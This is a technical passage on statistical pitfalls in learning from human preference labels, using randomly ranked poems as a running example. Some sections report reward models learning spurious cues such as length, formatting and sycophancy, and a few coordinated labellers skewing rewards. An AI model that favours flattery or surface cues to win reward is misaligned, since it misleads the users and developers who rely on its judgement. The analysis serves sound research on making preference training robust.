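The remedies also tend to rely on each noisy label having a correct version. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists six earlier methods that smooth, reweight, filter or correct labels. When rankings are random, a label can record one person's true preference without helping to predict the next person's. Methods that use the policy's own margin to assess labels could even reinforce whichever poem got ahead by chance. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this risk and take several steps to reduce it. On MultiPref, their method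 gave the "tie" option only slightly more weight when people disagreed, averaging 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.081 for unanimous ones.

Label smoothing, one of the oldest remedies, counts each label as partly reversed, in proportion to an assumed error rate. It would handle the rain prompt correctly if the developer knew to set that rate to one half. The best margin would then be zero, and the policy would stay at the reference model. With a rate of 10 percent, which might suit the dataset as a whole, the best margin for a single label is ln 9, or 2.2. At β = 0.1, that still multiplies the odds of the chosen poem over the rejected one by e²², relative to the reference model.

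According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), errors from noisy labels can accumulate when developers run DPO in several rounds and update the reference model each time. Under the KL formula, each round multiplies the previous policy by a new exp(r/β), so with random rankings the random rewards would add up. Suppose ten panels of five labellers rank the rain poems, with one panel per round and β = 1. After ten rounds, the top poem would typically have about 55 percent of the probability. Fitting one reward model to all fifty labellers' rankings and training once would give the top poem about 16 percent.

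### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a model of pairwise preferences. Two policies play a game, and the one whose response people prefer wins. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can raise its win rate by changing on its own. Because the method does not need a single scale of quality, it can represent Condorcet cycles.

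Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the equilibrium corresponds to maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each option so that no other lottery beats it on average in head-to-head votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

In the game for the rain prompt's population, every policy wins half the time against every other, so every policy is an equilibrium and every lottery is maximal. With a KL penalty, each player's payoff is one half minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the only equilibrium is for both players to stay there.

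Samples of labellers are different because every pair of poems has a majority. About two in three random panels of this size have a Condorcet winner, and Nash learning without a penalty would then train the model to write that poem every time. With the remaining panels, the model would write a mix of several poems. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, the equilibrium is a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that the mixture includes at least three responses. Since a Condorcet winner becomes rare as responses are added, they argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularisation, whereas fully optimised RLHF tends to collapse to a single response.

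An experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues supports the contrast between RLHF and maximal lotteries. They simulated a population in which three rankings of red, green and blue were equally common and formed a Condorcet cycle, then trained small language models on 2,048 comparisons. The RLHF model learned to always answer with one colour, which was green in the run they report. The model trained to approximate a maximal lottery gave each colour about a third of the time. The three colours had equal Borda scores in the population, so an ideal reward model would have scored them equally, and the RLHF model favoured one only because of an accidental difference.

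That population had real majorities of two to one, which 2,048 comparisons are enough to detect. If its rankings had been uniformly random, with a different person making each comparison, the directions of the three majorities would have been nearly independent coin tosses. In about three cases out of four, one colour would have beaten both others, and the maximal lottery would have given that colour all the probability.

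The worked panel has no winner. D, A and H form a cycle in which each majority is three to two, and the equilibrium gives each of them a probability of one third. The other five poems get zero because they do too poorly against these three, even though a majority cycle runs through all eight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can omit responses in this way, and they give an example in which one of four responses gets no probability.

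It is hard to say this mixture preserves minority preferences, even within the panel. It leaves out C, labeller 2's favourite, and B, labeller 4's favourite. Labeller 4 ranks D, A and H third, fifth and seventh, an average of 5, and would have done better with a poem picked at random. A policy that wrote each labeller's favourite a fifth of the time would have kept both B and C.

The objection is stronger for the population. The poems are in the mixture because of which labellers happened to be asked, and new labellers would give a draw from it an average rank of 4.5, the same as a draw from any other policy. The mixture offers more variety than D alone, but less than the reference model already had. Liu and colleagues' argument, like their case against reward models, works better for a fixed panel of experts or for a population with a real cycle, such as the one in the colour experiment.

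Adding labellers solves the problem only if there is a penalty. With 1,001 labellers, nearly 60 percent of random panels would still have a Condorcet winner, and the unpenalised equilibrium would give that response all the probability even if it won each comparison by only a few votes. Liu and colleagues study this unpenalised limit. As the panel grows, the win rates approach one half and the possible gain from moving away from the reference model shrinks, so with a fixed penalty the equilibrium returns to that model.

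## Testing whether a prompt's rankings are uniformly random

In the examples so far, most of the damage comes from treating a chance result as a shared preference. A developer who suspects this can test for it if every labeller ranked the same responses and the records show who gave each answer. The developer first looks for an order that the labellers share. If there isn't one, the developer then checks whether they ranked at random, held firm but unrelated rankings, or split into groups with opposing preferences.

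### Looking for a shared order

The standard measure is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. Take the Borda scores, and let S be the sum of their squared distances from the average score. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Kendall's W is 1 if all labellers give the same ranking and 0 if every response has the same Borda score. The rewards from a Bradley-Terry fit also depend on these scores, so a high W means the rewards are widely spaced.

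Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.2 for five labellers. To judge whether a larger value could be chance, multiply W by m(n − 1). The result is the Friedman statistic, which under impartial culture roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight responses, it exceeds 14.07 only 5 percent of the time. Five labellers therefore need a W of 14.07/35, or about 0.40. (The approximation is slightly strict for so few labellers, and the exact threshold is about 0.38.)

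In the worked panel, S is 224, so W is 0.21 and the Friedman statistic is 7.5. Random rankings produce a value at least that large nearly 40 percent of the time, so the panel provides no evidence of a shared order, even though its fitted rewards are far apart.

*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), for example, collected pairwise preferences from four people with long experience of data visualisation, and used W to check their combined ranking before using it to choose an automatic judge. Four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25, so a value that looks like modest agreement may be due to chance.

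With m labellers, the average Spearman correlation between labellers is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). Spearman correlation is −1 for two reversed rankings and 1 for two identical ones. A W of 0.40 from five labellers therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0.25. If the population's average correlation is 0.25, a test with five labellers has only a roughly even chance of detecting the agreement. With 25 labellers, the test has about the same chance of detecting an average correlation of 0.04.

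The Friedman test can miss majorities that cancel out in the Borda scores. In Sauermann's circular population, A beats B by seven to one, but every poem has the same average rank. Comparing labellers two at a time with Kendall's tau can detect this pattern. Tau is the share of pairs of poems on which two labellers agree minus the share on which they disagree. It averages 0.25 in the circular population and zero under impartial culture. Five labellers give ten values of tau, and under impartial culture their average is within about 0.18 of zero 95 percent of the time. The average in the worked panel is 0.04.

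Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and Zampetakis (2021), in *Private and Non-private Uniformity Testing for Ranking Data*, prove that two rankings can be enough for such a test if the list is long. Their test uses simple pairwise statistics, and tau illustrates why it works. For two random rankings of eight responses, tau has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a value of 0.1 is unremarkable. For 1,000 responses, the standard deviation is 0.02, so a value of 0.1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

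The theorem compares uniform rankings with one alternative, the Mallows model. This model has a central order, and a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair it reverses. The model does not describe a population with two opposed orders. *Identity testing for Mallows model* (2021) develops tests of how tightly rankings cluster around a central order, but the most powerful version is impractical even for medium-sized data.

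### Coin-tossers and opposed camps

If the first tests find no shared order, three explanations remain. The table gives the results to expect when five labellers judge all 28 pairs of rain poems one pair at a time.

| | Coin-tossers | Unrelated firm rankings | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average W | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Circular triples per labeller, out of 56 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Same answer when asked again | 50% | 100% | 100% |
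| Kendall's tau between two labellers | 0, give or take 0.19 | 0, give or take 0.29 | 1 or −1 |

A labeller who decides all 28 pairs by coin toss is easy to recognise, since the number of circular triples has a standard deviation of only 3.2. This check doesn't work if the interface asks people to drag the poems into order, because an ordered list cannot contain circular triples. Someone who orders the poems at random passes every check in the table except the repeated question.

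Repeating questions also requires fewer questions than looking for circles. A coin-tosser has a 1/32 chance, or about 3 percent, of answering five repeated pairs the same way both times. A developer would need eleven separate triples, or 33 questions, to reach a similar level of confidence with circles.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using repeated questions to monitor labellers, and compares this with the usual method, in which an expert checks a sample of each person's labels. In the paper's model, a labeller judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random for the rest. The paper estimates that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per person, because most pairs in those datasets are close calls.

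Expert checks would not identify random labellers on the rain poems. If the population is evenly split, a careful labeller and one who answers at random both agree with the expert half the time. Repeated questions still distinguish them because they compare each labeller's answers only with that labeller's own earlier answers.

When people are asked twice, the rate at which they repeat their choice usually falls between the 50 percent expected from coin tosses and 100 percent. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants preferred the same response again in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If careful answers never changed, this rate would mean that participants answered carefully on 36 percent of the pairs and at random on the rest. This estimate is rough because careful people do change their minds and participants could also call the responses "about the same",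 both of which lower the rate. Remembering the first answer would raise it.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives a simple way to use such retests, which is to take how often two different people disagree about a pair and subtract how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The difference measures lasting disagreement. On an evenly split pair, it is 50 percentage points if everyone has a firm preference and zero if everyone tosses a coin. At the 68 percent retest rate, it would be 18 points.

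The result assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. Repeats also can't distinguish a careless labeller from a careful one who sees no difference between the responses but has to pick one. Saravanan and colleagues show that telling them apart requires letting labellers abstain or call a tie.

Lasting disagreement can come from unrelated rankings or from opposed camps. The Friedman test does little to distinguish these cases because the opposed camps' rankings largely cancel out. If five labellers split three to two between exactly opposite rankings, W is only 0.04. If they split four to one, it is 0.36, still below the threshold. The test detects a shared order only when all five come from the same camp, which happens one time in sixteen.

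The correlations between labellers' rankings show whether the labellers form opposed camps. In the worked panel, the ten values of tau range from −0.57 to 0.50, with a typical size of 0.32, close to the 0.29 expected from uniform rankings. If the five labellers came from two opposed camps, every value would be 1 or −1.

Real camps are rarely that pure. In the earlier example of a population split over rhyme, the correlations would cluster around 0.57 and −0.57. Their typical size would be 0.59, twice what uniformly random rankings would produce, but the average W would still be 0.2.

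### Why anonymous votes are not enough

Pooling discards who gave which answers, so it rules out every check that tracks individual labellers. Even the Friedman test fails, although it uses only Borda scores, which pooled votes provide.

Suppose the worked panel's Borda scores came from 140 people who each judged one pair, with five votes per pair. Random independent votes spread the scores much less than random full rankings do, so the statistic for the same scores is three times as large, 22.4 instead of 7.5, and now exceeds the threshold of 14.07. If every vote were an independent coin toss, a value that large would occur in about one dataset in 460. The same 140 votes are therefore strong evidence of a shared preference if 140 people cast one each, but unremarkable if they come from a few people's full rankings.

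Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices between a single pair of responses reveal only the share of people who choose each one. If two populations have the same win rates, any test that uses only these votes to tell them apart must be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

More anonymous votes don't help determine whether disagreement comes from noise, lasting differences or hidden ties. In a simulation with 512 such votes per pair, a rule that used only those votes did little better than guessing. Adding both repeated questions and the option to abstain allowed a rule to distinguish all three.

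Keeping a labeller's identifier next to each answer costs almost nothing, whereas reconstructing that link later is usually impossible.

### How many labellers a test needs

Five labellers cannot establish a preference between two responses at the usual 5 percent significance level, because five labellers choosing at random would all agree 6.25 percent of the time. Six labellers can, but only if they all agree.

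Lee's rule from the section on vote counts gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a preference. Many researchers accept 80 percent, which requires about 1.96/δ² labels, where δ is the difference between the population win rate and one half. That is about 785 labels for a win rate of 55 percent and 200 for 60 percent.

Full rankings need far fewer people when the whole list has a shared order. The last column of this table assumes that each person ranks eight responses with evenly spaced Bradley-Terry rewards, so the win rate is an average over the 28 pairs.

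| Win rate of the better response | People needed for a single pair | People needed with full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 785 | about 115 |
| 60% | about 200 | about 30 |

The Friedman test needs fewer rankings because it uses all 28 pairs to test one question. If one poem wins 60 percent of the time against seven equally good rivals, the test needs about 150 rankings. It is less sensitive in this case because 21 of the 28 pairs are evenly matched.

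Testing hundreds or thousands of prompts makes false alarms a problem. If a developer tests 1,000 prompts at the 5 percent level and all the rankings are random, about fifty prompts will still appear to have a shared order. Testing pairs separately makes this worse, because a prompt with eight responses has 28 pairs, and each can produce a false alarm. Developers usually use a stricter threshold, such as one that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts. They can then ask new labellers to rank the responses to those prompts.

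The other 950 prompts haven't been shown to be random, because a test with five labellers will miss most weak preferences. Testing whether the prompts as a group contain any shared preference is easier. Under impartial culture, the average W over 1,000 prompts with five labellers each should be 0.200, with a standard error of 0.003. An average of 0.22 would be strong evidence that labellers share preferences on some prompts, even though it corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.025. It wouldn't identify which prompts those are.

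### What an agreement rate can hide

Most published datasets come with a single figure for how often labellers agree. If two labellers agree on 73 percent of pairs, they could be choosing at random on 54 percent of pairs and always agreeing on the rest, since 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.46 = 0.73. Labellers could also be splitting 84–16 on every pair, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Every pair in the second case has a better response to find, compared with only 46 percent of pairs in the first.

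A developer needs at least four labels per pair to tell these datasets apart. With three, the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from the agreement rate and is just under 60 percent in both. Five labels reveal a clear difference:

| Votes on a pair | Coin tosses mixed with unanimous pairs | 84–16 on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 49% | 42% |
| 4 to 1 | 17% | 40% |
| 3 to 2 | 34% | 18% |

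Recent agreement rates don't settle whether a prompt's rankings are uniformly random. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, contains 1,331 verified pairs of responses. A double-blind check on 5 percent of them, or about 67 pairs, found agreement of around 80 percent. Labellers would agree at that rate if they tossed coins on 40 percent of the pairs and always agreed on the rest, or if they split 89–11 on every pair. With so few pairs in the check, the true rate could be 70 or 90 percent.

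Agreement also depends on what labellers are told to look for. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to judge responses to prompts that include an image, with three people on each. In pilot studies, some experts marked responses down over ambiguous details, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions, unanimous agreement about whether a response was correct rose from 61 to 75 percent, and the rate of "non-disagreement" about which response was better rose from 63 to 75 percent.

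The new instructions changed what labellers were asked to judge as well as how carefully they judged it. Labellers who look for factual errors may agree even if they have quite different tastes in captions. The final dataset also leaves out comparisons where the three experts gave three different answers or where most of them saw no difference, so it contains less disagreement than the experts expressed.

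### How far real preferences are from uniform

Evidence from elections suggests that exactly uniform random rankings (impartial culture) are rare. In *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) reconstructed possible voter preferences from seven elections in which people could approve of several candidates. The majorities formed a consistent order in six of the elections and produced cycles in the other. They conclude that such orders may be more common in practice than social choice theory suggests.

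A lack of cycles is, on its own, weak evidence against uniformly random rankings. With three responses and many labellers, random rankings would also give a consistent majority order 91 percent of the time. The sizes of the majorities are much stronger evidence. If 10,000 labellers rank at random, a typical margin between two responses is about 100 votes. A 55 to 45 percent result is a margin of 1,000 votes, which is ten standard deviations from a tie.

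*The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* compares the Condorcet, Borda and plurality outcomes of four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates and many voters. It finds a consensus among the three methods, in contrast to the worst cases in the theoretical literature. Under impartial culture, where voters rank candidates uniformly at random, a large electorate choosing among five candidates has no Condorcet winner about a quarter of the time, so the other two methods would often have no such winner to match.

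Elections are an imperfect guide to the rain prompt because candidates campaign, belong to factions and have reputations, all of which give voters reasons to agree or form camps. Creative writing by language models is a closer comparison. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test set of such writing with 1,200 pairs of responses in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres including poetry. The researchers removed responses with factual or grammatical errors so that the choice within each pair would depend on creativity, style and emotional effect.

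A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8 percent accuracy on the English pairs. If those labels were coin tosses, any model's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points around 50 percent, so chance cannot explain this result. Four ordinary reward models, which output a single score, failed to learn the preference in the labels and averaged 52.7 percent over the two languages.

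The gap between the two kinds of model is smaller than it looks from those figures, because 81.8 percent is the best single result and the three reasoning models average about 65 percent over both languages. The ordinary models' average may also contain an error, since two models have almost identical scores in every English genre.

Eleven annotators trained for eight hours, including practice on examples with an agreed answer, and then scored responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers included a pair in the test set only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response and the scores differed by at least one point.

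This selection can't explain the 81.8 percent. If the scores had been random, two of the three annotators would still have leaned the same way on 63 percent of pairs, but no model could have predicted which way from the text. The result is therefore good evidence that trained readers share some preferences about creative writing. But selection removes many of the pairs that divide people, and training gives annotators a common standard, so the result is little help in estimating how often five untrained people would agree about rain poems.

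Infinity-Chat comes closer to that situation. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot and chose fifty for detailed study. For each question, they sorted responses from many language models into 15 clusters and took one response from each, so that the choices would differ. They formed ten pairs per question and asked 25 people to judge each pair on a five-point scale with a middle option for similar quality. They also collected 25 quality ratings for each of the 750 responses. The study had 2,296 participants.

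Disagreement, measured by entropy, was common. Entropy is highest when people's choices are spread evenly over the five options, and most pairs were towards the high end. On some pairs, every option had nearly the same support.

Entropy can be considerable even when all the labellers prefer the same response, as when half call it "slightly better" and half call it "much better". A count of how many labellers favoured each response would be easier to interpret. If everyone chose a side at random, about 22 of the 500 pairs would still split 18 to 7 or more unevenly. Twenty-five labellers are also too few to detect many real preferences, since a pair with a 60 percent win rate would reach such a split only about 15 percent of the time.

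The quality ratings do reflect some shared judgement. If the average ratings were pure noise, a model's scores would nearly always correlate with them at between −0.07 and 0.07. Jiang and colleagues report average correlations of 0.33 for reward models, 0.31 for language models acting as judges, and 0.36 for a measure of how probable the text is under a language model. These figures combine responses to all fifty prompts, so part of the correlation may come from some prompts receiving better responses than others. Such differences between prompts could produce a correlation even if people's rankings within each prompt were unrelated.

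The correlations were lower for responses of similar quality and for responses people disagreed about. The researchers take this as a sign that models handle such cases poorly. But some decline should occur even with a good model, because responses with similar ratings leave little variation to predict. If a prompt's rankings were truly random, the correct correlation would be zero.

The same study also bears on ordinary preference data, where responses often come from a single model. When the researchers drew fifty responses to a prompt from one model, the average similarity in meaning between them exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. People who must choose between two nearly identical river metaphors may pick at random. Their votes would then split evenly even if they lacked the firm, unrelated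 rankings that impartial culture assumes.

These studies suggest that labellers often split almost evenly on individual pairs of responses to prompts about taste, but that exact impartial culture is unlikely. Trained readers share some preferences, and the retest results suggest that many individual choices are unstable. None of the studies had the same people rank a full set of responses and then repeat some of their judgements. If 25 people each ranked all 15 Infinity-Chat responses to one prompt, a Kendall's W above 0.07 would be evidence of a shared order, and five repeated comparisons per person would show how many of them had been choosing at random.

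## Deciding whether the prompt can teach a model anything

If the rankings are exactly uniform, a pooled label gives no information about which response is better. A sixth labeller's ranking of the rain poems is independent of the first five, so the chance that this person prefers D to G is one half, however the first five ranked them. More labellers, a larger reward model or a different loss wouldn't change that.

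Each ranking takes 15.3 bits to specify, so the panel's five full rankings contain about 76 bits of information. All of it is about the five labellers, and pooling removes their names.

### Corrections for noisy labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that every pair has a correct label, which a labeller reverses with some probability ε, and corrects the DPO loss accordingly. Write L(d) for the ordinary loss, −ln σ(d), where d is the margin in favour of the chosen response. L(−d) is then the loss with the label reversed, and the corrected loss is

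((1 − ε) L(d) − ε L(−d)) / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over the labeller's possible errors, equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the error rate ε between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real data. It adds that the loss's denominator reaches zero when ε is one half, where the labels are pure noise and "no learning is possible".

On the rain prompt, the correction does harm well before that point. If a share p of the panel prefers one poem to another, fitting the corrected loss is the same as fitting the ordinary loss to a win rate of

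(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For a vote of three to two, p is 0.6. An ε of 0.2 raises the win rate to 67 percent, and an ε of 0.4 raises it to 100 percent. The closer ε comes to one half, the more the method exaggerates a chance majority. Multiplying through by the denominator doesn't help at one half, because L(d) − L(−d) equals −d. Each label would contribute −d/2 to the loss, and the poem with more votes would get an infinite margin.

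Labellers 1 and 4 disagree about D and G, but neither made an error that the formula could correct. Label smoothing suits this case better because it shrinks margins towards zero. *Provably Robust DPO* treats that shrinkage as a bias, which is accurate when a correct label exists.

### Training on the absence of a preference

A model can learn that people share no preference if the developer labels the responses as tied or uses a target of one half instead of picking a winner. With a target of one half, the fitted rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference model.

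Leaving the pair out has a different effect from including it with a target of one half. Suppose that training on other prompts has led a reward model to score D 1.5 points above G because D is longer. If the data doesn't include the rain poems, nothing corrects that gap. If it includes them with a target of one half, the model's predicted win rate of 82 percent for D is 32 percentage points too high, and training narrows the gap. The network uses the same parameters for other prompts, so the correction also affects similar ones. That helps if people are evenly divided on those too, but otherwise does harm.

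A developer can also use the panel's win rate as the target, called a soft label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators persistently disagree, the distribution of their answers is a better target than any single vote. With a large panel, the soft labels for the rain poems would all be close to one half, but with five labellers they would differ from one half by 19 percentage points on average.

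Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, studied this problem with images that several people had labelled. When each image had only a few labels, training on individual votes worked better than training on their average, especially where those votes were further from the full distribution. However, they show that drawing one vote at random in each pass over the data has the same expected objective as using the average, so on a three-to-two split both methods train the model towards 60 percent.

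A better target accounts for how win rates usually vary on similar prompts. If the true win rates on poetry prompts average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a four-to-one vote supports an estimate of only about 51.4 percent. This adjustment prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't identify the prompts that divide people most. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds a similar limit outside preference data. A uniform adjustment can match the overall distribution of labels with few annotators, but ranking the items by how uncertain they are takes many annotators per item, regardless of smoothing.

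### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward gap of zero doesn't show whether a poem leaves everyone lukewarm or divides people into admirers and critics. To capture the difference, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a spread of scores for each response. One version gives response A a mean μ(A) and a standard deviation s(A), and treats each comparison as a contest between two random draws:

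P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The spread represents differences between labellers, or between the criteria they apply, so it remains even with unlimited data.

Pairwise votes can show that people's ratings of a response are spread out when the responses have different mean ratings. Suppose nearly everyone prefers B to C. If A wins about half the time against each of them, some people must rate A above both and others must rate it below both.

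Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on a dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so DPL detected the conflict without data on which criterion each labeller used.

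The spread was also useful for safety. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. For a DPL model that scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate was 13 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

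None of this works on a prompt with uniformly random rankings. If the means are equal, the numerator in the formula is zero and the win rate is one half whatever the spreads are. Poem D could have a spread of 0.1 and poem G a spread of 10, and the population's votes would fit equally well. A second version of DPL, which assigns probabilities to a list of possible scores, has the same problem, because any distribution gives the right win rates if all eight poems share it. Any spread the network predicts for the rain poems must therefore come from other prompts or from details of training.

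With a panel of five labellers, chance majorities make the fitted means differ. If all the poems have the same spread, r² averages about 0.17 on random rankings instead of the correct value of zero.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove more broadly that win rates alone cannot determine the means and spreads, even when means differ, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every win rate unchanged. They solve this by adding judgements of single responses. Two labels for each response record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one, which is enough to determine both the mean and the spread.

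Readers of the rain poems could say whether each poem is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. With those thresholds at −1 and 1, if 84 percent find D acceptable and 16 percent find it excellent, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures for G are 60 and 40 percent, its mean is also 0, so the two poems would tie in a vote, but G's spread is about 4.

Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets where preferences diverge. However, they took the threshold labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. A developer who wants to know how much readers differ would do better to ask them directly.

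Asking people to choose the best of three responses also reveals more than asking them to compare two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can show whether people who like one response tend to like another, and that pairwise choices cannot. If the population that is evenly split over rhyme chooses among two rhyming poems and one unrhymed poem, the unrhymed poem gets half the votes and each rhyming poem gets a quarter. Under impartial culture, each poem would get a third, although every pairwise vote is tied in both populations. Best-of-three votes reveal this difference even if they are anonymous.

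### Weak cues that people share

Suppose people's tastes in poems are unrelated, except that they pick the longer of two poems 52 percent of the time. A developer would need about 4,900 labellers on one pair for an 80 percent chance of detecting this. But 10,000 comparisons on different prompts have a standard error of half a percentage point, so 52 percent is four standard errors above chance. Preferences for particular poems cancel out across prompts, but the preference for length does not, so a reward model that shares its parameters across prompts will learn to give longer poems higher scores.

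A 52% preference for the longer poem gives a reward gap of only ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. That is small compared with the gap of 0.6 that chance typically produces in a panel of five. But if the reference model writes two poems equally often, this gap makes the policy 2.2 times as likely to write the longer one at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 3,000, so the policy would almost always write the longer poem.

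A large network can also pick up cues that nobody cares about. If 100 irrelevant features each distinguish the two responses in every pair, the one that best fits 10,000 random votes will typically match about 51.4 percent of them. Collecting four times as many votes would halve this chance excess over 50 percent, while the real preference for length would stay at 52 percent.

There is some direct evidence that conflicting preferences leave room for such cues. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained a series of reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. They report in an appendix that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the models tended to learn spurious patterns such as text format. They could avoid this by writing down beforehand what a good response to each prompt should offer and leaving out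 pairs that conflicted. They give no figures, and they left the finding out of the main paper because they had not studied it enough. Still, it is consistent with the arithmetic, since opposite preferences about content cancel and a slight shared preference about format remains.

*UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface features that predict the label in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. The paper describes the construction of one subset, Ties, as neutral between labels, but length still had an odds ratio of 2 there. With that ratio, if half the rejected responses exceed a given length, two thirds of the chosen ones do. In another subset, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant.

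Besides length, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among these cues. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. All five showed statistically significant sycophancy, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

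Removing one cue without side effects is hard. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favour the longer response. According to the paper, training may then exploit related features instead, such as flattery or a confident tone.

Whether a weak cue is a bias depends on what the votes are for. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this distinction for agreement with the user. Where a program can check the answer, a reward for agreement means the developer specified the reward badly. In preference data, the same tilt is "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". In the rain example, people pick longer poems slightly more often. They may enjoy them more, or quick readers may take length as a sign of effort, and pairwise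 votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

### A few coordinated labellers

A small group can have a similar effect if its members agree in advance, because labellers who rank at random have no majority preference to outweigh theirs. Suppose 100 labellers compare poem G with a rival, and ten always vote for G. If the other 90 rank at random, G wins outright about 83 percent of the time and ties another 5 percent. If each of the 90 instead had a 60 percent chance of choosing the rival, G would win only about 17 percent of the time.

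A coordinated group needs a smaller share of a larger panel to win, because the spread in the random vote count grows only with the square root of the panel's size. Among 1,000 labellers, ten coordinated votes win 61 percent of the time and thirty win 82 percent.

Labellers who rank all eight poems can also influence the Borda scores that a reward model follows. If ten of 100 labellers put G first and the rankings are otherwise random, G gets the highest score about 60 percent of the time, instead of 12.5 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers under the Borda rule can have a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, someone whose favourite is D could rank its closest rival last.

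Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, attribute part of the problem to the policy's sensitivity to very narrow majorities. They propose that a group's power to promote its favourite should depend on its share of the population.

A rule called random dictatorship does this by picking one labeller at random and using that person's favourite. With ten coordinated labellers among 100, G's probability would rise from 12.5 to about 21 percent. However, the rule needs each labeller's favourite, and Kim and colleagues show that pairwise win rates don't determine how many people favour each response. Their method therefore works out which shares of favourites are compatible with the win rates. This rules out very little for the rain population. Only half the population prefers D to any given rival, and everyone who puts D first must be in that half, so at most half can have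 D as a favourite. The same limit applies to the other seven poems.

### Keeping track of who answered

A developer who knows which labeller gave each ranking can use it to tailor responses to that labeller. For example, labeller 2 put C first and labeller 4 put B first. If the model gives each labeller their favourite response, the average rank of the responses they read improves from 4.5 to 1.

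Finding a favourite among eight poems doesn't require a full ranking. It takes seven comparisons if the winner of each is compared with the next poem, and stopping early still gives much of the benefit. The winner's average rank is 3 after one comparison, 2.25 after two and 1.8 after three.

Under strict uniformity, the developer still has no information about a new user's preferences. Even a known person's ranking is a poor guide to that person's view of new poems. If the model writes a ninth poem, it is equally likely to take any of the nine places in labeller 2's ranking, regardless of how the first eight were ordered. The developer can say only that C, labeller 2's top-ranked poem, would beat the new one eight times in nine.

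Personalised reward models usually rely on similarities between labellers, which strictly uniform rankings rule out. *PerSPL* (2026) explains that each user provides few comparisons, so existing methods share information across users. It adds a common pool of unlabelled responses and predicts which of them each user would prefer. *PEBS* (2026) observes that a single reward model can be accurate overall and still serve individual labellers badly. It uses partial pooling, which pulls each labeller's estimates towards the group's, most strongly where that labeller has given little data. On the rain prompt, the group's win rates are all one half, so partial pooling would only weaken the estimates of people's real preferences.

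Sharing information between labellers works as soon as their tastes have some structure. In the population split over rhyme, one comparison between a rhyming poem and an unrhymed one shows which camp a person is in. That settles 16 of the 28 pairs, and guessing the other 12 gives an overall accuracy of 79 percent. The result also applies to new poems that nobody has ranked.

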